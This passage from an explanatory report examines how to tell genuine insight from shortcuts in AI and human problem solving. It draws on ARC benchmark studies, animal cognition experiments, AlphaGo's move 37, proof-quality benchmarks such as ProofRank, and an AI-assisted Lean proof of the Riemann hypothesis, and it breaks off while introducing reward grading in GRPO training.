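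People saw pictures, so they could not have sorted colours by their digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. They reply that others had cited high scores on these digit tables as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that they dispute this inference.

An unintended rule may still be a good one, because generality matters more than resembling human thinking. In a puzzle about containers, Gemini checked whether the background next to a cell connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers classed this as unintended, but it is a sensible way for a computer to decide what lies outside a closed shape. By contrast, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This worked for all the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail if a sparse shape were on top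 of the stack. The label "unintended" covers both rules, so the 27% doesn't measure how many correct answers relied on rules that would fail elsewhere.

The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ? in puzzles from two ARC collections and gave them to a newer model, GPT-5.2. This change should make no difference to a solver who uses the intended concepts. On the easier collection, the model's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the digits. The symbols may also have been harder to read as a grid, so the test does not prove that GPT-5.2 was doing arithmetic with colours.

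Rules also changed between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule received the same classification all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle. The rule also may not describe how the model reached its answer on that attempt, although the rules matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

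### When accuracy understates ability

When the puzzles used pictures instead of digits, accuracy erred in the opposite direction. The table compares the share of puzzles for which a model gave a correct grid with the share for which it gave an intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. All the models could use Python.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
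|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

All three models found the intended rule more often than they solved the picture puzzle. They often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, then applied a good rule to the wrong starting point. An evaluator who counted only correct grids would give Gemini less than 6%, although it found the intended rule in almost a quarter of the puzzles.

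On text, Claude stated the intended rule about as often as o3 did, even though Claude's accuracy was 20 points lower. Much of o3's lead came from correct answers for which it stated a different rule. Current models are much stronger than these three, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison still shows that two models with a similar grasp of the intended concepts can get very different scores.

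### Ten new inputs for each rule

A rule that works by accident should fail when the input changes enough. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConceptARC at Scale* with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new tasks that each give three examples and then ten test grids that follow the same rule. They tested only models with downloadable weights, not the leading commercial ones.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. An evaluator who tried each task once would therefore credit the model with many rules it could not apply reliably.

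Solving all ten grids is a hard test because slips add up. A model that knows the rule but makes a mistake on 5% of grids would get all ten right only 60% of the time. If Qwen3.5-27B had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of tasks. It solved all ten in 23.2% of tasks, which suggests that it knew some rules well and others only weakly or partially. The number of correct grids out of ten is more informative here than a pass or fail.

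Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Mondorf and colleagues checked every task by hand, and the models between them solved all ten grids in 68.9% of the tasks. The researchers also trained a small network from scratch, which completed 2% of tasks after three examples of each rule and 58.3% after 24 examples, so a model given too few examples may learn only part of a rule.

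They also compared the models' internal activity for pairs of tasks, and found more order than the scores would suggest. They measured how often two tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar activity than two tasks with different operations. Chance would give 50%. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B the figure reached 73.4%, and it was still 71.6% when they compared only tasks that looked alike. Tasks with the same ConceptARC concept were less tightly grouped, at 64.5%.

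So the model's internal activity reflects what a task does to objects, even in tasks with quite different rules, which fits the idea that it has learned something general. But Mondorf and colleagues call the link to behaviour correlational, because they did not alter this activity to see whether the answers changed. A model could represent the operation correctly and still choose the wrong objects, or not use the representation.

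### Insight in people

Psychologists cannot observe insight directly in people either. One of their standard tests uses false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver has to correct by moving one stick. For example, moving a stick from the seven to the six turns VI = VII + I into VII = VI + I. A harder type is III = III + III, where the solver has to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign. Many people never think of this because they assume that only the numbers can change.

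Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, asked 189 people to think aloud while they tried five of these problems. One group got problems that all needed the same type of move, and the other got problems that each needed a different type. In the first group, the estimated chance of success rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth. In the second group, it stayed between 32% and 39%.

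After their first success, people in the repeated group solved 83.7% of the remaining problems, compared with 44.0% in the mixed group. Some of this gap probably reflects problem difficulty rather than insight. The share of problems solved ranged from 19.2% to 80.7% across types, and a person in the repeated group who had solved one problem was more likely to have an easy type, so their remaining problems would be easy too. The rise from 32% to 75% is better evidence, because it includes everyone in the group and the order of the problems was random.

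People in the repeated group also began to name the type of problem or say that it resembled an earlier one. These remarks rose from 0.3% of what they said on the first problem they solved to 2.1% on later successes, and stayed close to zero in the mixed group. Nasvytis and Fan conclude that people can often put a transferable insight into words. But 2.1% is a small share, and when the researchers trained a program to identify which group people were in from what they said about the same problem, it did no better than chance. The groups differed much more clearly in what they did on the next problem than in what they said.

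A simpler explanation here too is that someone who has once succeeded by changing the plus sign may just try that first next time, without understanding the equation any more deeply. The experiment did not include a problem on which this habit would mislead people, and Nasvytis and Fan did not ask them whether they had felt a sudden "aha".

### Pigeons, boxes and a crow

Animal research offers a famous case in which clever behaviour later looked more ordinary. In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee, after jumping in vain for a banana hung out of reach, suddenly moved a box towards it, climbed up and took it. Köhler saw this as insight, but Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues later got pigeons to do much the same (*'Insight' in the pigeon*, 1984).

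They first taught each bird to push a small box towards a green spot, with no banana present, and separately to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. The birds also learned that jumping and flying at the banana never worked. Then they hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the spot. The first three birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, began rather suddenly to push the box towards the banana, stopped underneath it, climbed up and pecked.

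Nobody had trained the birds to push the box towards a banana, so the behaviour was new, but Epstein and colleagues could predict it from the training. Birds that had learned to climb but not to push never moved the box. Birds that had learned to push without a target pushed it around aimlessly, and one of them reached the banana only after more than 14 minutes. The researchers suggested that the successful birds treated the banana like the spot they had learned to push the box towards. Once the box was under the banana, the scene matched their climbing training, so they climbed.

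*Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that supports this account, in which Luciano trained two pigeons to push the box away from the spot. In the test, one pushed the box away from the banana and the other did not push it at all. A bird that understood what the box was for would have had no reason to push it away.

The best test was in *"Insight" in pigeons* (Cook and Fowler, 2013), which repeated the original result with two pigeons. Both reached the banana in about two to three minutes, though one had failed at first and needed more training. The experimenters then added a second box, which the birds had also learned to push but could not stand on. A pigeon that understood how a box helps should move only the useful one, but the pigeons moved both about equally. Either habit or understanding could explain success with one box,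 but they predicted different actions when the second box was added.

The other case is Betty, a New Caledonian crow that in 2002 bent a straight garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Nobody knew of wild crows bending their tools, so this looked like an invention. Most children cannot solve the same problem until they are about eight, according to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*.

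In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) reported that wild crows also bend tools. They watched 18 wild-caught birds make hooked sticks, and 10 of them bent the shafts. One wedged its stick into a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done. Betty had spent her early life in the wild, so she may have followed a routine that crows already had. Tool bending may be ordinary for a crow even though it is difficult for a child. Similarly, a step that would seem inspired to a mathematician may be routine for a model trained on many more papers than the mathematician has read.

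Rutz and colleagues leave open the possibility that Betty understood something about what she was doing. In a later experiment, she bent straight strips of aluminium and straightened curved ones, which suggests that she adjusted her actions to the task. Rutz and colleagues regret that the original study lacked a simple control task in which the wire would work without bending. If Betty had bent it anyway, habit would have been the better explanation.

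Even a convincing result in animals would not show that they have the same kind of insight as people. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, points out that psychologists often identify insight in people by asking whether they felt a sudden "aha", while animal researchers look for solutions that simple learning cannot explain. Shupe argues that these are different phenomena and that much of the animal research would be clearer if it were described as research on means-end reasoning. An "aha" is an especially poor sign of insight in language models, because a model can write the word whether or not its representation of the problem has changed.

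### What vindicated move 37

AlphaGo's move 37, from the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, is probably the best-known strange move by a computer. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than experts would normally play in that position. It estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. Lee resigned the game, and AlphaGo won the match four games to one (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*).

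The win alone is weak evidence that the move was good. Suppose AlphaGo, as the stronger player, would have won 90% of the time if the move was good and 80% if it was poor. Someone who had thought a good move and a poor one equally likely should then raise the probability that the move was good from 50% to only 53%. A better test would be to have strong programs play thousands of games from that position, half with move 37 and half with the move experts expected, and compare the results.

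Lee's opinion is stronger evidence, because a champion can judge a move without waiting for the result. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, quotes Lee as saying he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. Lee had the expertise to judge the move's quality and originality, but he could not see how AlphaGo had found it.

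DeepMind describes AlphaGo as combining two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. One network proposed moves, and the other predicted the winner from a given position. The program learned first from thousands of expert games and then from playing against versions of itself. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey explains that the search must have given Move 37 a very high value, because that value had to outweigh the very low chance that a human would play the move.

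Luck and recall of human games are therefore both poor explanations for Move 37. Search clearly played a part, but this does not necessarily make the move much less creative, though a forum user in *What was so great about Move 37* asks whether it does. Go has far too many possible continuations to try them all, so the search was useful only because AlphaGo could judge positions it had never seen. The rest of the match showed that this ability carried over from one game to the next.

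AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is good evidence that it had a general grasp of Go, and Lee's reaction to move 37 is good evidence that the move was strong. Neither shows that the move came from a specific new idea that AlphaGo could use elsewhere. Researchers could test this by moving a few nearby stones so that the move no longer worked, then checking whether AlphaGo stopped choosing it. They could not ask AlphaGo to explain the idea, because it did not produce language.

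### A sequence of tests

An evaluator who suspects that a model's unusual solution shows insight can test it in four steps.

1. Search for precedents.
2. Vary the problem.
3. Ask for the general rule.
4. Apply the idea elsewhere.

The search for precedents comes first because it helps the evaluator choose the variations. For 8,051, it would quickly find the same worked example in textbooks, so the evaluator should avoid famous numbers in the variations. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because a precedent can exist without being found. Betty's precedent took more than a decade to appear in print, and a FrontierMath contributor had forgotten his own slides.

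The variations should include some on which the method still works, such as 9,991, and some on which a rival explanation predicts a mistake. On 5,959, a model that relies only on the pattern in 8,051 will stop after the first square. On 8,049, a model that applies the method to everything will do a lot of unnecessary work. These numbers serve the same purpose as Cook and Fowler's second box. It is best to use several numbers of each kind and run each more than once, since a single mistake is weak evidence.

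The third step requires more than having the model state the rule, because a model can recite a rule that it cannot use. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) introduces five tests of whether a model can use the rule of an ARC puzzle. The table adapts these tests to the difference of squares.

| Test | Version for the difference of squares |
|---|---|
| Define the rule | Write a program for any odd number, and say why it works |
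| Classify examples | Say which of 9,991, 5,959 and 8,049 the method will factor quickly (the first two) |
| Generate an example | Find a six-digit number that works on the first try, such as 249,991 = 500² − 3² |
| Edit a faulty example | Correct 9,991 = 100² − 9² with as small a change as possible |
| Invert the rule | Find a number for which the method ends at 60² − 11² (3,479) |

The five models in the study produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of 400 public ARC puzzles but passed all five further tests for only 21% to 58%, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points per model. The tests also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest grid accuracy, at 63.4%, but passed all five tests on 38.6% of puzzles, ahead of MiniMax M2.5, which got 72.9% of the grids right but passed all five tests on 20.6%.

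Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each of five tests would pass them all only 44% of the time. The models did better than their scores on the separate tests would predict if the results were independent, because a model that passed one test on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others. No group of people took the five tests, so we also don't know how many of them a person who had solved the puzzle would pass.

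On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed every test, Beger, Yi and Mitchell found that giving it each of the five different tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one kind of test given five times. The advantage is modest, and without the test that asks for a new example it nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%). Variety also helps catch a model that relies on a memorised recipe, which may pass any number of tests of one kind, but this comparison does not measure that benefit.

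The fourth step is to set a problem that has the same structure but does not look like the first one. An evaluator could ask how many right-angled triangles with whole-number sides have a shorter side of 15. If the other two sides are *a* and *c*, then

$$c^2 - a^2 = (c-a)(c+a) = 225.$$

Each way of writing 225 as a product of two different numbers gives a triangle. There are four (1 × 225, 3 × 75, 5 × 45 and 9 × 25), and the last one gives the triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17. A model could also find these by trial and error, so the evaluator should replace 15 with 1,155. The longest side can then be as large as 667,013, which makes trial and error by hand impractical. But 1,155² has 81 divisors, and a model that uses the connection can pair them up and answer 40 without finding any triangles.

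## Judging correct proofs for originality and understanding

A grader who has confirmed that a proof is correct may still want to know whether it is original, whether the solver had insight and whether the proof explains the result. For example, here are two proofs that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 for every whole number *n*. The first checks the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. For *n* = 0 to 5, the expression equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. Replacing any other *n* with its remainder doesn't change whether *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6, so these six cases are enough. The second proof factors *n*³ − *n* as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so their product is a multiple of 6.

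Both proofs are complete, but the second better explains why the claim is true. A reader can also reuse its idea, for example to show that the product of four consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 24. But as with a pairing argument copied from a book, a grader can't tell from this who had more insight. Someone who knew the factorisation well might still have checked six remainders because that was quicker. Originality is a separate question because it depends on what other people have done.

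### Scoring originality

Teachers were scoring originality before AI researchers were. In a multiple-solution task, a format associated with the mathematics educator Roza Leikin, pupils solve one problem in as many ways as they can. *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies* (Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar, 2026) describes three qualities that researchers look for in the results: fluency, the number of distinct methods a pupil produces; flexibility, the ability to use several strategies and pick a suitable one; and originality, how unconventional and insightful a method is.

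The number of methods a pupil produces can differ from the number of ideas behind them. For example, a pupil who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them, by doubling the list and by using the average has used three methods, but a strict grader could see one idea in all of them.

A grader can most simply measure how unconventional a method is by counting how many other people used it. If 2 of the 40 pupils in a class pair the numbers, the method is rare, at 5%. In a class that learned it the week before, 36 of the 40 might use it. The argument is the same in both classes, and a pupil in the second class might have thought of it without the lesson.

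Pradhan and colleagues automated this kind of comparison for an algebra game in which, for example, pupils turn 11 + 55 + *y* + 89 + 45 into 100 + *y* + 100. They trained a model to convert each pupil's sequence of steps into a list of numbers, so that similar strategies get similar lists, and measured how far each solution was from those of other pupils. The resulting measures of uniqueness and diversity were related to how well pupils did on later tests. That makes them useful for studying learning, but a solution can also be far from the others because the pupil took aimless steps.

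*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to language models, dividing creativity into quality, novelty (how far an answer departs from the usual ones) and diversity (how much a model's answers differ from one another). For mathematics problems, a solution is novel if it differs from the reference solutions. One problem asks for the largest power of 2 that divides 13⁴ − 11⁴. A neat solution factors the expression into 2 × 24 × 290 and counts the factors of 2, which gives 2⁵, or 32. A solver could also calculate 28,561 − 14,641 = 13,920 and halve it until the result is odd. If all the reference solutions used factoring, the plain calculation would count as novel.

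Hou and colleagues found that novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with their other measures across 17 models and eight tasks. They suggest this is partly because novelty means different things in different tasks. A high novelty score is not a reliable sign of general creative ability.

### What ProofRank measures

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark for comparing correct proofs. It has 382 competition problems with known final answers, and models must write a full proof for each. A judge model filters the proofs by checking the final answer and then whether every step is justified. On a sample of 200 solutions, this filter was right 93.5% of the time.

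| Measure | How Petrov and colleagues obtain it |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | A model shortens the proof as much as it can without changing the argument, and they divide the old word count by the new one |
| Computational ease | A judge model picks the proof that relies less on heavy calculation |
| Cognitive simplicity | A judge model picks the proof that is easier to follow |
| Diversity | A model groups four attempts at a problem by technique, and they measure the spread |
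| Adaptivity | They ask for a particular technique and count the correct proofs that really use it |

Each comparison between two models uses only problems that both solved, because wrong proofs can look very elegant. Without this condition, the five most accurate models fell on 18 of 20 scores, while a weaker model, Step-3.5-Flash, rose sharply. Its incorrect solutions were often short, high-level arguments that didn't work.

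For diversity, let *p*ⱼ be the share of a model's correct solutions to a problem that use technique *j*. The score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

| Four correct solutions | Diversity |
|---|---|
| All use the same technique | 0 |
| Three use one technique, the fourth another | 0.56 |
| Two techniques, twice each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Four different techniques | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |

This metric gives the highest score to a model that produces four different textbook proofs and zero to one that finds the same new proof four times, so it does not measure originality. The score also depends on the number of correct solutions, since a model that solves the problem only once cannot score above zero.

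The table shows results for five of the models. The length ratio is a proof's length divided by the length of its shortened version, averaged over each model's proofs.

| Model | Accuracy | Length ratio | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 0.25 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 0.37 | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 0.36 | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 0.40 | 52.1% |
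| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 2.39 | 0.41 | 27.2% |

Accuracy correlated strongly with adaptivity (a rank correlation of 0.89), as expected, since a proof has to be correct to count. It correlated only weakly with the other four measures (0.2 to 0.4). Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the problems but wrote three and a half times as much as it needed to.

The diversity scores are low. The smallest score above zero is 0.56, so GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 0.25 means that all of its correct solutions used one technique on more than half of the problems. But this reflected the model's habits more than its ability. When Petrov and colleagues asked for four different methods in a single response, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 1.42 distinct methods per problem, the lowest of the 11 models they tested this way, to 3.05, the highest. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find other methods should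 ask for them.

### Asking people which proof is more insightful

Insight is not one of the five measures, but Petrov and colleagues asked people about it directly in a small study that they left out of the ratings. Three of the authors and an outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of solutions. They had first tried scoring each solution from 0 to 5, but the scores were too inconsistent to use.

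The instructions described an insightful solution as one that shows why the result holds, connects different ideas and "leaves the reader with a reusable lesson". People agreed on which solution was more insightful 85.1% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Random choices would agree about half the time. Agreement with the outsider was 81.8%, but on only 22 pairs. So people with similar training can judge insight fairly consistently, at least for competition problems.

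One of their examples asks for the largest number of rooks that can stand on a 2,025 × 2,025 board if no rook may attack four others. A rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction along its row and column. Gemini 3 Flash counted the rooks at the ends of each row and each column, then subtracted those it had counted twice. Step-3.5-Flash argued as follows:

1. A rook attacks four others only if it has a rook on every side. In an allowed arrangement, every rook therefore has at least one direction with no rooks between it and the edge.
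2. If the rook is in the interior of the board, the border square at the end of that direction must be empty.
3. Two interior rooks can't point to the same empty border square, because only one rook can be the first from that edge.
4. There are therefore at least as many empty border squares as interior rooks, so the total can't exceed the number of border squares, 4 × 2,025 − 4 = 8,096. Filling the border reaches this number.

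Both annotators found this proof more insightful, although it was longer and more verbose. Its argument also works for a 10 × 10 × 10 cube where no piece may attack six others. Every interior piece again points to an empty cell on the surface, so the maximum is the number of surface cells, 1,000 − 512 = 488.

In this report's terms, the annotators were judging explanatory value. The proof helps a reader, but Step-3.5-Flash could have found the argument, adapted it or remembered it. Telling which requires tests on related problems, because comparing finished proofs can't distinguish these possibilities.

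How much a proof explains also depends on how it is written and who reads it. GLM-5 solved the rook problem with the same idea but wrote it as a formal lemma about a mapping. Two annotators who compared this proof with a counting argument by GPT-5.4 disagreed about which was conceptually harder.

### Why rarity is a poor sign of insight

Petrov and colleagues also grouped the models' solutions together with human ones, mostly from public forums. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions used techniques that appeared in none of the human solutions. They warn against reading this as evidence of new mathematics, since their collection of human solutions is incomplete.

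The methods used in the unusual solutions are more informative. In geometry, where 47.3% of GPT-5.4's solutions matched no human group, models often used coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry. People know these methods too, but may avoid them in a contest because the calculations are long. In number theory, the models often used obscure techniques from the literature. Some of these solutions are probably unusual because the models will do long calculations, and others because the models recall the literature very well.

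Conversely, 31% of the human solutions matched none of the models', but that alone does not show that the people had more insight.

Scoring by rarity can also miss insight. The pairing method for adding a list is common because it is a good idea and teachers pass it on. A pupil who works it out alone will get less credit than one who finds a roundabout calculation that nobody else would bother with. Counting how many people used a method is a reasonable way to measure originality within a group, but a grader who wants to find insight has to look at what the method does.

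### What Lean guarantees about the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude makes the difference between correctness and explanation unusually clear. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line in the complex plane, which gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The theorem is now proved, but the November 20 release contained only 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

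Lean's kernel is the program that checks each step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the checks on university servers. The five main theorems, which also cover a generalized hypothesis about related functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no missing argument was added as an extra assumption. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. An error could have gone undetected only if both kernels had the same bug.

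People can benefit from a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. For example, Gary Miller's test from the 1970s can prove that a number *n* is prime by trying every base up to 2(ln *n*)², provided that the hypothesis is true. For a 100-digit number, that is about 106,000 bases. Once the hypothesis is proved, anyone who runs the test can rely on the result.

### What a reader still lacked

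A mathematician who wanted to learn from the proof was in a much worse position. Alpöge wrote that it would be routine to produce a "huge, unreadable document" with all the details. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read the Lean code for eight hours a day at ten seconds a line would need about 5,900 days, or more than 23 working years.

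Alpöge's four-page announcement gave some idea of the method. It descends from Stepanov's argument for a similar problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. That argument relies on polynomials that have the same root several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates repeated roots with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, or about 1,000 when *X* = 1,000,000.

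Other readers quickly pieced together an outline, which appears in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026):

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes, which holds throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push such a sum over the limit, so there are no zeros there.
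3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The last two steps are well understood, and almost all the difficulty is in the first. On November 22, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of several AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which the guide fully proves. The Lean code already proves the theorem, so the gaps are only in the explanation, but they are in the part of the proof that a number theorist would most want to understand.

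Three days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Reading it at the same speed would take 26 days instead of 23 years. A "readable" edition is about four times as long.

Researchers can publish a formal proof and a readable one together. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about fluids by Alpöge and two colleagues, who had written a human-readable proof and also formalised it in Lean. The Riemann proof was the least digested.

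A readable account of a computer-checked proof is useful only if it describes the same argument. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written and Lean proofs of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the two did not correspond. A reader of such a written proof might understand an argument that no computer had checked.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

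De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share, for two main reasons. A proof lets a mathematician believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle anyone can check the argument alone. It also contains ideas that others can discuss and use in new work. On this view, 17 million lines that nobody can follow do not serve the purposes of a proof, even if a computer verifies them.

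The argument about ideas is strong. In the first days after its release, the Riemann proof gave other mathematicians much less that they could use than a good paper would have.

The argument about checking is less convincing. Someone who compiles the code has to trust the kernel and the computer, but not Alpöge. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already trust one another outside their own specialities, and that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Torres describes an example of the risk from the same day, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another expert had already spent months going through it. Within about eight hours, Vakil posted an update: several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Although the draft was written for people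 to read, it was far less certain than the Lean proof.

If a proof had to be intelligible to count as a proof, the status of the Riemann hypothesis would depend on how far readers had got with Rubinstein's guide. It might be proved for a few specialists before it was proved for everyone else. It is clearer to say that the theorem is proved but that its proof has so far explained little.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists declared in "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", by Terence Tao and others, that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They accepted that AI can solve such problems, but thought companies were harming mathematics by using them as benchmarks.

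In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes writing a paper whose main theorem was easy to prove once the definitions were right. Finding the definitions was the hard part, and other mathematicians went on to use them. But Bessis's reputation came mostly from a later paper, which used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. When only people proved theorems, a difficult theorem usually came with ideas of this kind, so rewarding the theorem was a reasonable proxy for rewarding the ideas. The proxy fails if a system can prove theorems without producing ideas that people can use.

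This is a good reason not to rank models only by the famous problems they solve. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, shares most of these concerns but points out that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof is not illuminating. If an AI answered a question that had bothered Idrissi for years, Idrissi would be glad to know the answer but would still consider the work unfinished.

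Others hold that a checked proof is simply a proof. They can appeal to the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones (Nesterov 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). This definition doesn't require a reader. Nesterov adds that mathematicians have praised this standard but never really written their papers to it, so it describes what makes a theorem certain better than it describes what mathematicians do.

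In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) says that people who complain about insight are partly moving the goalposts, as critics have after each earlier success in AI. That seems unfair to the mathematicians, because Bessis and Idrissi both cite William Thurston, who argued in the 1990s, long before any program could prove hard theorems, that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding.

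Letovsky's other, more useful suggestion is that a proof nobody can follow may have an equivalent that people can, and that one way to find it is to shorten the proof by using known concepts and removing repetition. The 76,000-line version supports this. It is about 220 times shorter than the original and took only five days to appear. But the shortest proof isn't always the clearest. Sernau's readable edition is the longer of the two, and annotators in the ProofRank study preferred the longer rook proof. When Petrov and colleagues pressed models to be as brief as possible, the models often left out important steps, and a typical model's accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points.

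Understanding can follow a checked proof, but someone has to do the work of explaining it. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were starting to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up. Bessis describes a risk of claiming a theorem early. Years ago, Bessis announced one on the last slide of a talk and hoped that a younger mathematician would write it up, but the announcement had removed the incentive. Alpöge has promised to explain the Riemann proof, and its fame will attract plenty of help. The hundreds of lesser results that OpenAI released in October may go unexplained for much longer.

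### Whether an unreadable proof counts against insight

The size of the proof is weak evidence that Claude found it by brute force. A formal proof has to spell out details that a person would skip, and the rewriting showed that more than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary. A mathematician with a deep idea and no time to tidy up might also produce an enormous formal proof if a machine did the typing. Alpöge announced the result within a week of finishing it.

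If systems with and without insight would both produce unreadable code at this stage, the code's unreadability is not evidence of whether Claude has insight. A readable account would not settle this either, because someone else may have written it. Rubinstein's guide, for example, is the work of a mathematician and three companies' models, so its clarity is not evidence about how Claude found the proof.

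The proof's existence is better evidence. Claude could not have remembered a proof that nobody had found, and a blind search through possible Lean steps would never have reached one this long. Something must have guided the search, perhaps a grasp of the central structure, or perhaps wide knowledge of existing techniques combined with extensive trial and error. Trial and error is possible because Lean rejects every step that fails. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which would fit either explanation.

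Alpöge's account suggests that Claude had insight. Alpöge reports combining two ideas in a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested the chain's length, √*X*, and Alpöge mentions tens of other suggestions that were as striking. Alpöge is an expert who watched the work, so the account deserves more weight than a stranger's impression of the code. But Alpöge works for the company that made Claude, chose which suggestions to mention, and contributed some of the main ideas. The announcement also omits how many bad suggestions came before the good ones.

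A full record of the conversations would show whether Claude proposed √*X* for a reason that it then used elsewhere in the proof, or tried many lengths until one worked. Alpöge expects the method to prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. If Claude could predict which parts of the argument would have to change for this, and then make those changes without Alpöge's guidance, that would be much stronger evidence of insight than the length or readability of the first proof.

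## Rewarding the process in training

Developers can also use a grade to train a model, and mistakes in the grade then affect what the model learns. In GRPO, a common method, the model samples several solutions to a problem and a checker gives each one a reward. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. How strongly it does this depends on each solution's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

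### Two solutions and three rewards

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with this problem: if *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4, what is *xy* + 1/(*xy*)?

A sound solution multiplies the two equations. The left side expands to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*) and the right side is 12, so the answer is 10. A lucky solution might also multiply the equations to get 12, but then subtract 2 because there are two unknowns.

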